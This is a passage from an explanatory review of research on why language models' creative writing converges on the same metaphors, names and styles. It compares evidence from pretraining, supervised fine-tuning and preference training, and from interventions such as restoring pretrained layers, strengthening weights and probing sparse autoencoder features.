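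The causes can also add up. A slight preference for familiar metaphors would give the river metaphor a higher reward, and a weak penalty would magnify that advantage. As the metaphor appeared in more of the model's outputs, it would then have more influence on later updates.

Other researchers have changed what preference training rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several such methods. One selects good but rare answers for the training data, another gives unusual answers more weight, and a third rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. The formula suggests these methods could work, since an unusual answer becomes more likely if its reward is high enough. Their success would depend on whether the scoring can tell original answers from merely odd ones.

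### Averaged tastes and competing goals

Lost variety doesn't by itself make any single piece of writing bad, since a model could in principle give everyone the same excellent poem. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models and wrote the RLHF Book, offers several reasons why AI prose is flat. These are opinions informed by his experience training models, and the essay doesn't test them.

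During preference training, developers have to balance style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, which are all easier to measure. Companies optimise for an average user, although users disagree about what good writing is. The people who produce the training data are often paid per item, so they have a reason to pass over an answer that takes time to appreciate. Developers also train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, but Lambert thinks the best writing expresses a clear opinion.

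The point about averages follows from the same formula. Suppose half of the raters love spare prose and half love lush prose. Each group gives its favourite style 1, the other style 0 and a bland style 0.6. The average rewards are then 0.5 for spare, 0.5 for lush and 0.6 for bland. If the three styles start out equally common and β is 0.05, the bland style makes up 79% of the output after training, although it was nobody's first choice. Real raters may not split this neatly, but the general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

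Lambert believes developers could train a language model to be a great writer, but only by rebuilding all of post-training. He sees little commercial reason to try, because companies won't sacrifice mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. He says GPT-4.5 wrote a little better than its rivals but was too slow and expensive to keep running. He also thinks literary prose would be worse for most of his own uses of AI, where he wants information quickly. On this view, models write flat prose partly because companies give customers what they usually ask for.

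*Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, also attributes a recognisable house style, which it calls "ChatGPTese", to preference training. It mentions models that would not write unrhymed poetry. Rhyme may have been an easy way to earn a good rating, which would explain this result better than a preference for competent poems alone.

### Lines that impress at first reading

The blogger nostalgebraist noticed a different fault in DeepSeek's R1 model. His essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* describes fiction crammed with "eyeball kicks", a term he took from Allen Ginsberg for flashy phrases. Scott Alexander's May 2026 post about the essay on Astral Codex Ten, *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, gives examples from R1 and an experimental OpenAI fiction model. In one, a woman finds her shadow "coiled beneath the kitchen table like a serpent made of smoke".

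The bloggers nostalgebraist and Coagulopath both listed habits that recur across models. These habits include reusing a small stock of images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and joining something abstract to something physical, as in "a jar of laughter". Coagulopath thought that anyone who had read about ten R1 samples could recognise its style on sight. These observations come from careful reading, not from counts in a controlled sample.

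Alexander suggests that preference training produces the habit because raters with little literary training reward lines that sound profound at first, and a model of limited ability learns a few tricks that reliably produce them. He compares this with a Kenyan writer's account of school essay exams, for which pupils memorised lists of "wow words" to impress the markers. But Alexander says only that the two models were "likely" trained with RLHF, and he doesn't test what their raters rewarded.

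He defines bad taste as overusing easy tricks that almost everyone likes at first, and good taste as leaving room for subtler effects. But he doubts that sophisticated taste brings more pleasure. He writes that his young daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he can remember getting from anything. If he is right, a model that pleases ordinary readers with showy lines may be doing what its raters wanted, even if experts dislike the result.

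Preference training can encourage showy lines, such as a story opening about a shadow made of smoke, despite typicality bias toward the familiar, because it usually scores answers to one request at a time. A rater who sees a single startling image may enjoy it and reward it. The reward is the same whether the model has used that kind of image once or a thousand times, so training doesn't discourage the repetition that later readers find tiresome. Researchers could test this explanation by showing raters ten stories from the same model at once and training on their ratings of the whole set.

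## Whether the sameness begins in pretraining or in post-training

Preference training can narrow a model's output, but other stages of training may narrow it more. The developers of a few open models publish a copy from the end of each stage, so researchers can see when the answers become alike. Two studies of such models reached different conclusions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that most of the variety disappears during post-training, often during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that the sameness is already in the base model and that post-training only brings it out.

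### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all from one base model. The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its SFT examples came from two other reasoning models. The Instruct line answers directly and was trained on data from a wider range of sources. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL). The developers made the RL-Zero models by applying RL directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

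The researchers sampled 16 answers to each request and calculated the average cosine distance between them. They covered 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. The table shows how much each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Line and task | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
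| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | – | – | −7 | 93% |
| RL-Zero, stories | – | – | 0 | 100% |

The Instruct line seems to lose variety more gradually, but its developers began its SFT with the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety in its own SFT. The Instruct SFT restored 24 points, and DPO then removed 23. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to broader data, but acknowledge that retraining an already narrowed model may have its own effects. On stories, the two lines hardly differ, and SFT accounts for most of the loss in both.

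The RL-Zero result is weak evidence of what RL would do to fiction, because none of the rewards targeted creative writing. A model judge chose the RL-Zero stories over the base model's only about half the time, so the training probably left story writing almost unchanged. RL removed much more variety where its rewards applied directly. On school mathematics problems, the last stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's variety, as one would expect when rewards concentrate probability on a few answers.

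SFT uses no rewards, but it trains a model to imitate its examples, including how varied they are, and other assistants wrote many of Olmo's examples. The Think line learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the Instruct data included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. All these models had already been through post-training. Olmo may therefore have lost variety at SFT by copying models that had lost theirs earlier, in their own preference training.

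### Better stories that resemble each other

Karouzos and colleagues also measure variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of modes. They apply the usual formula for the effective number to the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between texts, so near-duplicates count as less than one text each. For example, two stories with a cosine similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4 stories. On Reddit writing prompts, the base model's 16 stories scored 6.9, and each finished assistant's stories scored 2.6.

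Sixteen stories that all had a similarity of 0.8 to one another would count as 2.7 stories, whether they shared a plot or just a genre and a tone. A count of two or three therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the assistants had only two or three plots.

The assistants' stories were also much better, according to GPT-4.1 mini, which preferred them to the base model's stories 97.3% of the time. Model judges are known to favour machine prose, but that bias matters less here because machines wrote both stories. Some of the base model's variety was probably worthless. On a measure of how many different phrases the stories used, the base model scored 0.23 and the assistants about 0.80, perhaps because the base model often got stuck repeating itself.

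For tasks with checkable answers, the researchers could discard the wrong answers and measure variety among the correct ones. On one coding test, less than 10% of the lost variety was among correct answers, and the rest came from having fewer errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost variety was among correct answers. Stories can't be filtered this way, so nobody knows how much of the drop from 6.9 to 2.6 came from fewer bad stories and how much from fewer kinds of good ones.

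Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared the same training stages with human writing. They cut off published stories partway through and had four versions of a larger Olmo model continue them. New Yorker stories sometimes stay on a topic and sometimes jump to another. The size of these jumps varied 8% less in the base model's continuations than in the human ones, so by this measure the model's writing was already slightly flat before post-training. The difference grew to 15% after SFT and 22% after DPO.

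In other ways, the base model was more extreme than the human authors. Its style varied about six times as much from story to story as theirs did, and 47% of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with about 20% of theirs. By the end of post-training, both measures had fallen below the human level, with style varying about half as much as in the human stories and 7.5% of sentences expressing conflict.

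Li and colleagues also compared five continuations of the same opening. The spread of styles was 83% of the base model's after SFT and about 40% after DPO. DPO thus reduced variety of style more than SFT did, whereas SFT caused the larger drop on the meaning-based measure that Karouzos and colleagues used. This may be because SFT narrows what stories are about and DPO narrows their style, but the two studies also used models of different sizes. The base model in the New Yorker test received only the story, while the later versions received an instruction in chat format, so the change at SFT includes the effect of the new format.

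### Answers without visible reasoning

A Think model might repeat itself because it reasons its way to the same plan each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the model skip its reasoning by starting each answer with an empty reasoning block. On most tasks, the answers stayed about as similar. The average distance between stories rose from 0.199 to 0.245, compared with 0.540 for the base model, so skipping the reasoning restored only about 13% of the lost variety.

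The likely explanation is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training changed how probable each answer is, and skipping the reasoning doesn't reverse that change. The Instruct models fit this explanation, since they write no reasoning and their stories were just as alike.

The paper's conclusion that removing the reasoning never restores variety is too strong. In its own tests on summaries of Reddit posts, removing the reasoning doubled the distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse, winning 12.5% of comparisons with a reference summary instead of 38.2%, so much of the regained variety may have come from bad summaries.

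### Thirty metaphors

Fortier and colleagues gave the 100 open-ended requests from the Artificial Hivemind study to two families of open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of post-training. After SFT, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was already between 0.71 and 0.81, depending on the model. By the end of post-training, it had risen to between 0.81 and 0.84. The researchers call the later increases modest, but in the two Tülu models, DPO removed about a third of the remaining distance between answers.

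Fortier and colleagues tested whether SFT creates this sameness or only reveals it by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instruction-and-answer examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that models tend to choose for those topics.

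The researchers then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic. The most common image for time was still a river. Nostalgia was most often a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. The main experiment trained only a small set of added weights. When the researchers repeated the experiment but trained all of the model's weights, a river appeared in 57% of the time metaphors and a photograph in 79% of the nostalgia ones. The most common image for doubt appeared in only 20%, so some topics have a much less dominant image than others.

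The river can therefore become the default metaphor even if the SFT data contains no river metaphors. The preference probably came from pretraining, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of the SFT data, because Claude wrote the 30 metaphors. Training on them may have taught the model to write like an assistant, which could make images that assistants often use more likely, even though none of those images appeared in the examples.

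### One sandwich or seven

The researchers next added a single metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the topic's most common image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. They also tried food metaphors, including "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". None of the food images became common, and 48% of the metaphors about time still used a river.

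Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify sameness but cannot introduce it. Their next test contradicts the last part, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they put it into the training data five to seven times. Seven copies make up less than 1% of the small dataset, but training went through the data 14 times, so the model saw even a single copy 14 times. SFT can teach an implausible image, though this evidently takes much more training than teaching a familiar one.

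A new default is easier to teach when it is already plausible under the starting model. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers reflecting opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Training on one side made it the default on new questions too, even when the starting model had favoured the other side. With SFT, this happened early in the first pass through the data. The trained models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. The questions were not creative tasks, but the results show that fine-tuning can overturn a preference as well as strengthen one.

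### Asking the base model directly

If the preferences come from pretraining, a base model should show them without any fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues tested this by giving three base models the start of a sentence to complete. With a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama's images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same opening, to imitate an assistant. These were the most common images with that prompt:

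| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

This is the best evidence that strong preferences can exist before post-training. Llama used a river metaphor more often here than after fine-tuning on the 30 metaphors.

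The base models' favourites changed with the prompt, however. When the researchers showed Llama three familiar metaphors about other subjects, it compared time to a river in 82% of its answers and to a thief in 17%. With three less conventional examples, the share for the river fell to 27%, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 images. Examples about nature led to more images from nature, such as mist and seeds. A base model seems to have learned many possible habits, and the prompt affects which one appears.

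Post-training can also change which image a model uses most often. Olmo's base model usually compared time to a thief, but the paper's sample answers from the SFT, DPO and final versions all use a river. In Llama, the most common image for language changed from a bridge to a map after the small fine-tuning experiment. Amplifying the base model's top choice would not produce either change.

The assistant prompt may also have led the base models to imitate existing chatbots. "Sure! Happy to help." is a typical chatbot opening, and recent web text contains many chatbot answers. Olmo's base training data also deliberately included assistant-style text. Some of the sameness in these base models could therefore come from the post-training of earlier chatbots. Testing a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would help rule this out.

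### Common words do not always win

A simple pretraining explanation is that models choose whatever appears most often in their training text. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency alone in the pretraining corpus did not predict which image a model would favour.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) found the same for single words. He asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as trees and vegetables. In only 14 categories, the models' favourite answer was also the one most frequent in general use. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, although it ranked 113th in general frequency among their 122 different answers. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have averaged 12% of the answers instead of 63%.

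Parikh's test does not rule out pretraining as the source of the sameness, because he used overall word frequency, while a language model learns which words occur in a particular context. "River" could be fairly rare overall and still be the most common word after "time is a". The models' answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data, so the models are not simply reproducing human habits.

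Fiction shows an even larger mismatch with the training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models with plain requests such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of them and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of just 11 words, including those two, appeared in 88.3%. The researchers then searched for the words in Olmo 3's training data. These are the rates per million words:

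| Word | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The two names are much more common in the post-training stories than in the pretraining ones, which suggests that post-training contributed to them. But only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data. The researchers counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair, so these figures don't show that the preferred stories contained more lighthouses than the rejected ones.

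Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the post-training stories, and leaves harmless tales about lighthouse keepers. Filtering alone could hardly explain the result, because raising a share of about 4% to 88% would require suppressing more than 99% of the stories that contain none of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno did not collect stories from Olmo's base model, so post-training may have amplified a preference for lighthouses that the base model already had, or created a new one.

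### Whether the two accounts conflict

A model can lose most of its variety at SFT even if the preferences behind the loss came from pretraining. Suppose 10% of a base model's metaphors for time read like an assistant's answers, and 87% of those use a river. The other 90% read like all kinds of text, and 10% of those use a river. Overall, about 18% of the metaphors use a river. Now suppose post-training raises the share that read like an assistant's answers to 95%, without changing how often each group uses a river. About 83% of the metaphors now use a river. Karouzos and colleagues would be right to report a severe loss of variety at SFT, and Fortier and colleagues would be right that the preference existed beforehand.

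Parikh's results are consistent with this. In three open model families, SFT moved models the most towards the answers that most models share, and later stages changed little. Parikh also describes work by Samanta and colleagues on random-generation tasks. In that work, SFT concentrated a model on a distribution already present in the base model, and preference training then narrowed the model's choices within that distribution.

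If the picture is right, a base model's measured variety depends heavily on the prompt. Karouzos and colleagues do not report how varied the base model's stories were under an assistant-style prompt. If its 16 stories counted as 3 under that prompt instead of 6.9, most of the apparent loss at SFT would be a change in the model's default way of answering. If they still counted as about 7, SFT would have removed variety that an assistant-style prompt alone does not remove.

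The studies also used different measures and settings. Karouzos and colleagues measured distances between whole answers at a temperature of 0.6, while Fortier and colleagues counted the main image in short metaphors at 1.0. These two kinds of measure can disagree. The temperature settings probably explain less than the measures do. At a temperature of 1.0, the base model's stories counted as 7.9 instead of 6.9, which widens the gap between it and the finished assistants, although the researchers did not repeat the check on the assistants. In the metaphor experiment, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 cut the leading image's average share from 39% to 28% but did not change which image led on any topic.

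Neither design can separate the effect of SFT as a method from the effect of the text it uses. The Think and Instruct lines differ in both their data and their starting points, and both learned from other assistants. Developers could separate the two effects by running SFT on the same base model twice, once with answers from many human writers and once with answers from assistants. Fortier and colleagues controlled their data more closely, but they fine-tuned one small model on about a thousand examples, whereas each Olmo line used more than two million. Their evidence also covers only metaphors on five topics. It makes it likely that a base model has latent preferences among short, conventional phrases, but gives little reason to think that it also favours a particular plot.

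The evidence suggests that sameness in metaphors comes from both pretraining and post-training. Base models have strong preferences that the right prompt can bring out, and post-training turns some of these into defaults, replaces others and can add new ones. For stories, supervised fine-tuning clearly coincides with a large loss of measured variety, but nobody has shown how much of the base model's variety the finished model could still produce. Prompts test this only indirectly, so some researchers look inside the network, for example by restoring a finished model's pretrained layers to see whether the variety returns.

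## Locating the loss of variety in layers, weights and features

If a finished model still holds variety that post-training suppressed, undoing part of that training should restore some of it. Karouzos and colleagues found that skipping a model's written reasoning restores little variety, which suggests the loss is in the weights themselves. Other researchers have restored whole layers, strengthened selected weights and searched for features tied to writing habits. They have changed what models write but learned much less about why the changes work.

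### Putting pretrained layers back

A base model and its finished version have the same layers with different weights, so a researcher can swap layers between them. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, introduce a method called Selective Layer Restoration, which puts one block of neighbouring layers in a finished model back to its pretrained weights. The hybrid needs no further training and costs no more to run. (This is a different team from the one that proposed verbalized sampling.)

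A 32-layer model has more than 500 such blocks, and judging stories from every hybrid would take too long. The researchers therefore chose the block using a stand-in task of 40 requests for a random digit or letter, such as a whole number from 0 to 5. Each answer is a single token, so they could read the model's probabilities without sampling.

They gave each hybrid two scores, validity and variety. Validity is the total probability of the allowed answers. Variety is the entropy of those answers after their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This entropy is the natural logarithm of the effective number of allowed answers.

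Suppose a model asked for a number from 0 to 5 gives "3" a probability of 60%, "4" 30%, and words such as "Sure" the other 10%. Its validity is 0.9. The probabilities of the two digits rescale to 67% and 33%, so the entropy is 0.64, compared with 1.79 for an even spread over all six digits.

The researchers then picked the block with the highest entropy among those that kept at least 90% of the finished model's validity. The chosen blocks were layers 12 to 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, 12 to 27 in Qwen2.5 7B and 17 to 27 in Gemma 2 9B, counting from zero. They used the same blocks for all the creative tasks.

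For each of 100 poem prompts, 100 story prompts and 100 joke prompts, they sampled 32 answers and calculated the average cosine distance between them. The table shows this distance before and after the restoration:

| Task | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 0.144 → 0.240 | 0.152 → 0.190 | 0.127 → 0.171 |
| Stories | 0.274 → 0.366 | 0.152 → 0.190 | 0.294 → 0.364 |
| Jokes | 0.251 → 0.332 | 0.095 → 0.190 | 0.208 → 0.294 |

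The average increase was 42.5%, raised by Qwen's jokes, whose score doubled from a very low start. The median was 34%. Qwen's results for poems and stories are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Quality fell by only 2.1% on average, but the judge was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no people rated the writing.

Zhang and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of the base and finished models across all layers. This raised diversity by 27.3% but lowered quality by 6.0%, so restoring one block gave a better balance between the two.

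In the paper's sample outputs, the finished Llama model was asked for a joke three times and each time told the same one, about a man asking a librarian for books on Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat. The hybrid told that joke once, then one about a fake noodle (an "impasta") and one about atoms that make up everything. These are all old jokes, so the hybrid regained some range but did not invent anything.

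All three stories from the finished model were about a curious girl called Luna. The hybrid's stories included a sea captain and a curious girl called Emily, but two of the three opened with a sunset "casting a warm orange glow". Six stories are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a model can regain variety and still write in clichés.

The study doesn't report how varied the base models' own poems and stories were on these prompts, so its results show that some variety returned, but not how much of the lost variety.

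### Whether the choice of block matters

Any disturbance to a network might make its output more varied. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues restored the same number of layers at the start or the end of each model instead. They ran this check only on factual questions with many right answers, such as naming a national park in the United States. The first figure in each cell is the share of the right answers that appeared at least once in 128 samples, and the figure in brackets is the share of samples that were correct:

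| Layers restored | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (99%) | 9% (100%) | 10% (99%) |
| First layers | 20% (97%) | 8% (97%) | 9% (99%) |
| Last layers | 27% (90%) | 21% (70%) | 23% (95%) |
| Chosen block | 46% (97%) | 23% (98%) | 31% (98%) |

In Llama and Gemma, the gain in variety depends on which layers are restored. Restoring the first layers did not increase variety. Restoring the last layers increased it, but less than restoring the chosen block did, and caused more errors.

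The Qwen results don't make sense as described. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, so the chosen block of layers 12 to 27 is the last 16 layers. The bottom two rows should therefore describe the same hybrid, yet their accuracy differs by 28 percentage points. Either the two hybrids differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention, or the paper misreports at least one of them.

The chosen blocks also vary in size, covering 6 of Llama's 32 layers, 11 of Gemma's 42 and 16 of Qwen's 28. All three start roughly 40% of the way through the network, which might reflect something these models share. Where the blocks end depends partly on the 90% threshold, because longer blocks generally gave more entropy and less validity. A stricter threshold could have produced shorter blocks, so a block's boundaries don't necessarily show where a mechanism starts and stops.

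The experiment does support the causal claim that the post-trained weights in Llama's middle layers help to keep its answers alike, because the answers vary more without them. But these layers may only pass on a signal favouring particular answers that forms in earlier layers, and replacing their weights could disrupt that signal. The restored layers also receive activations from post-trained layers that they never worked with in training, which could blur the signal.

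Researchers could also add random changes of the same size to the same layers, to test whether variety rises only when the weights return to their pretrained values. Another experiment would be to put the finished model's block into the base model. If the base model's answers then became more alike, the block's effect on variety would depend less on the other changes made in post-training.

### Strengthening selected weights

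Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, alter individual weights rather than whole layers. They wrote several sets of prompts, each with ten that invite originality and ten that ask for something conventional. One set includes "Surprise me" and "Be precise". The model reads both groups of prompts, and each weight gets a score for each group:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × Σ |xⱼ|

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j to output i, and the sum is the total size of input j over every token in the prompts. A weight scores highly if it is large and often receives strong inputs. In each layer, the researchers take the highest-scoring weights for the creative prompts (the top 10%, for example), discard any that are also among the highest-scoring for the conventional prompts, and multiply the rest by 1 + α. With α at 0.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.3.

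The method needs no examples of good creative work. However, the model reads the prompts during scoring but writes nothing, so the selected weights may matter more for recognising an unusual request than for carrying it out.

The first test was the Divergent Association Task, in which a person or model names ten nouns as different from each other as possible. The score is the average distance between the words' embeddings. Six models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families averaged the 94th percentile of human scores after the change, compared with the 88th for the best prompts. The researchers tried many settings for each model and kept the one that scored best on this task, so these scores are probably a little too high.

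Here too, the ten most common words from each unaltered model made up about a quarter of its answers, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common in all three families. Strengthening the weights cut the share of the ten most common words by 10 percentage points. It also raised the entropy of the models' word choices by 0.59 on average, which multiplies the effective number of words by about 1.8.

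The next two tests are better evidence, because the researchers kept the settings they had chosen on the word lists. In one, the Alternative Uses Test, the models suggested uses for objects such as a brick or a fork. In the other, they invented challenges for a game show. Schapiro and colleagues recruited 720 people, who each rated five answers from an original model and five from an altered one without knowing which was which.

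On alternative uses, originality rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations across the six models, and the gain was statistically significant in four. Surprise rose by 0.43. For the game-show challenges, originality rose by 0.40 and overall creativity by 0.24. These effects are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.36 means that a random answer from the altered model would beat one from the original model on originality no more than about 60% of the time. Each version of a model also gave only 20 answers per test, so the results are better evidence of how people rated those answers than of everything the model might write.

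The alternative uses also became less useful. One altered model proposed turning a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters found this original and surprising but scored it below average for usefulness. Schapiro and colleagues point out that the unaltered models' more original answers also tended to be less useful, with a correlation of −0.49. When they compared the altered and unaltered models on originality, surprise and usefulness together, the altered models' advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Under the standard definition of creativity, which requires both novelty and value, the method may have traded usefulness for originality without making the models more creative.

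### Why activation steering transferred less well

Activation steering did almost as well as the researchers' method on the word lists, with an average percentile of 93.9 against 94.1. But on the other two tests, people didn't reliably rate the steered answers as more original.

The most likely reason is that the researchers derived the steering direction from word lists, by subtracting the average activation for a model's worst lists from the average for its best ones. The direction may therefore partly represent "rare, unrelated nouns", which is little help in thinking of a use for a fork. Steering also adds the same direction at every token, whereas the effect of a strengthened weight depends on its input, which can vary with the text.

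The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the two methods used different data. When Schapiro and colleagues built a steering direction from the same kind of prompts they used for their own method, the direction did no better on the word lists than ordinary prompting.

However, steering did lower the average similarity between a model's answers on the alternative uses task, by 6.6% compared with 2.4% for the strengthened weights. A model's answers can therefore become more varied without people finding them more original.

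### Whether the selected weights are specific to creativity

Strengthening the weights reduced accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by about 3 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out any weight that also scored highly when the model processed MMLU questions. That roughly halved the number of weights they changed, but accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. The word-list scores rose slightly.

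The researchers conclude that the weights for divergent thinking and factual knowledge overlap too much to separate. They acknowledge that their scoring method may instead have failed to identify the weights that matter. If the excluded weights had been the ones that factual answers depend on, leaving them unchanged should have helped. Strengthening an equal number of randomly chosen weights would be a useful control.

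The layers involved don't match those from the restoration experiment either, although both studies used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Schapiro and colleagues had to strengthen weights in the last 26 of Llama's 32 layers to get the full effect on word lists, but in only the last 8 of Qwen's 28. Zhang and colleagues had restored a short block of layers in Llama and a long one in Qwen. Both results can be true, since undoing training and amplifying weights are different interventions, but neither identifies a single "creativity region".

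In a third study, *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a programming problem with techniques absent from a set of human solutions. The probes worked best on early layers. The researchers then gave extra weight to next-token predictions read from the five most informative layers and subtracted those from the five least informative. With this change, Llama and Qwen used more unusual techniques in their code, and the stories from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contained more varied phrases.

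Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit from restoring early layers, but they measured the variety of factual answers, not the novelty of code. Early layers could also contain information that predicts an unusual solution even if post-training narrows the output elsewhere. Probes trained on Llama's solutions didn't improve Qwen's, so Banerjee and colleagues had to train new ones on Qwen's own output.

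### Features for conflict and danger

Sparse autoencoders allow a finer search than testing whole layers, because researchers can test one feature at a time. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) used one to study a 14-billion-parameter model that their company, Pageshift Entertainment, had trained on about 6,000 public-domain novels. The autoencoder had 82,944 features, of which 64 could be active at each token.

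The researchers first had a language model read 3,600 of the novel-writing model's outputs and propose labels for recurring patterns, then merged these labels into a list of 1,632. A language model then marked the words where each label applied, and the researchers looked for features that were active around those words. They renamed the promising features after inspecting the passages that activated them. This process depends heavily on a language model's descriptions, so the causal tests that followed are the most important part.

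For each feature, the researchers chose a passage and two possible next words, such as "conflict" and "peace". They measured how much the feature shifted the model towards the word that fitted its label. A support score of s means that the feature multiplied the odds of that word over the other by eˢ. Six groups of features remained after a final check of the surrounding text:

| Label | Average support | Effect on the odds | Tests in the expected direction |
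|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 0.847 | × 2.33 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 0.527 | × 1.69 | 83% |
| Investigating a hidden truth | 0.142 | × 1.15 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 0.138 | × 1.15 | 61% |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 0.018 | × 1.02 | 44% |
| Generic explanatory paragraph | 0.016 | × 1.02 | 53% |

The first two features had clear effects. The high-stakes feature made "conflict" about four times as likely relative to "peace". The last two had almost no effect on average, and the secrets feature made "conspiracy" less likely relative to "romance", the opposite of what its label suggests.

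These tests measured only the choice of the next word, so they don't show whether suppressing the conflict feature would make a chapter's plot quieter, or whether a reader would notice any difference. A feature that favours the word "conflict" over "peace" might affect vocabulary much more than plot.

None of the six features concerns clichés, humour or prose quality. The generic explanatory feature seems closest to what expert readers dislike in machine fiction, but it had the smallest effect. The developers also started from a base model specifically to avoid the habits of an assistant, so the model's features may reveal little about why ordinary assistants write alike.

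Results in the same paper suggest that a model can attend to a plan without carrying much of it out, which is a reason not to read too much into its internal activity. The model wrote plans before each chapter, and about half of its attention (the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens) typically went back to the plans and other earlier material. Yet the first chapters of its original stories scored only 39% for following the book plan.

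### Recognising a style and producing it

Features can be very good at recognising machine-written text. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector from features of Gemma 2 2B, keeping only those whose written descriptions accurately predicted when they were active. On one test with unfamiliar text, it gave a random AI text a higher score than a random human text about 95% of the time. A conventional detector, fine-tuned from the same Gemma model, did so about 86% of the time. But Gemma was only reading the text, so the result doesn't show that these features cause the signs of machine writing when a model writes.

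The parts of a network that respond to a style may not help to produce it. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared the activity of individual neurons in GPT-2 Medium as the model read Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and an imitation by GPT-4. Of 32,768 neurons, 27,122 responded differently to the two texts. Switching off 50 of those that best distinguished the texts raised the style score of the model's own writing by 25.7%.

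This is weak evidence about literary style. The score uses simple measures such as word length and the frequency of commas and semicolons, the test used only three prompts, and the paper gives conflicting figures for how strongly the neurons distinguish the texts. But it illustrates why a correlation isn't enough to locate style. If 83% of the neurons respond differently to two texts, that difference does little to show where style is located.

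### Changing, locating and explaining

Researchers have changed a behaviour if their intervention alters the model's output. They have located it if they show that the unaltered model depends on a particular part for that behaviour, and that altering comparable parts doesn't have the same effect. They have explained it if they can describe what the part computes well enough to predict what the model will do in new cases.

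Training can change a model's behaviour without anyone needing to know which weights are responsible. Zierstek and colleagues trained a model on novels, and in the company's own evaluation, 32% of its first chapters kept a mystery open, compared with less than 8% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

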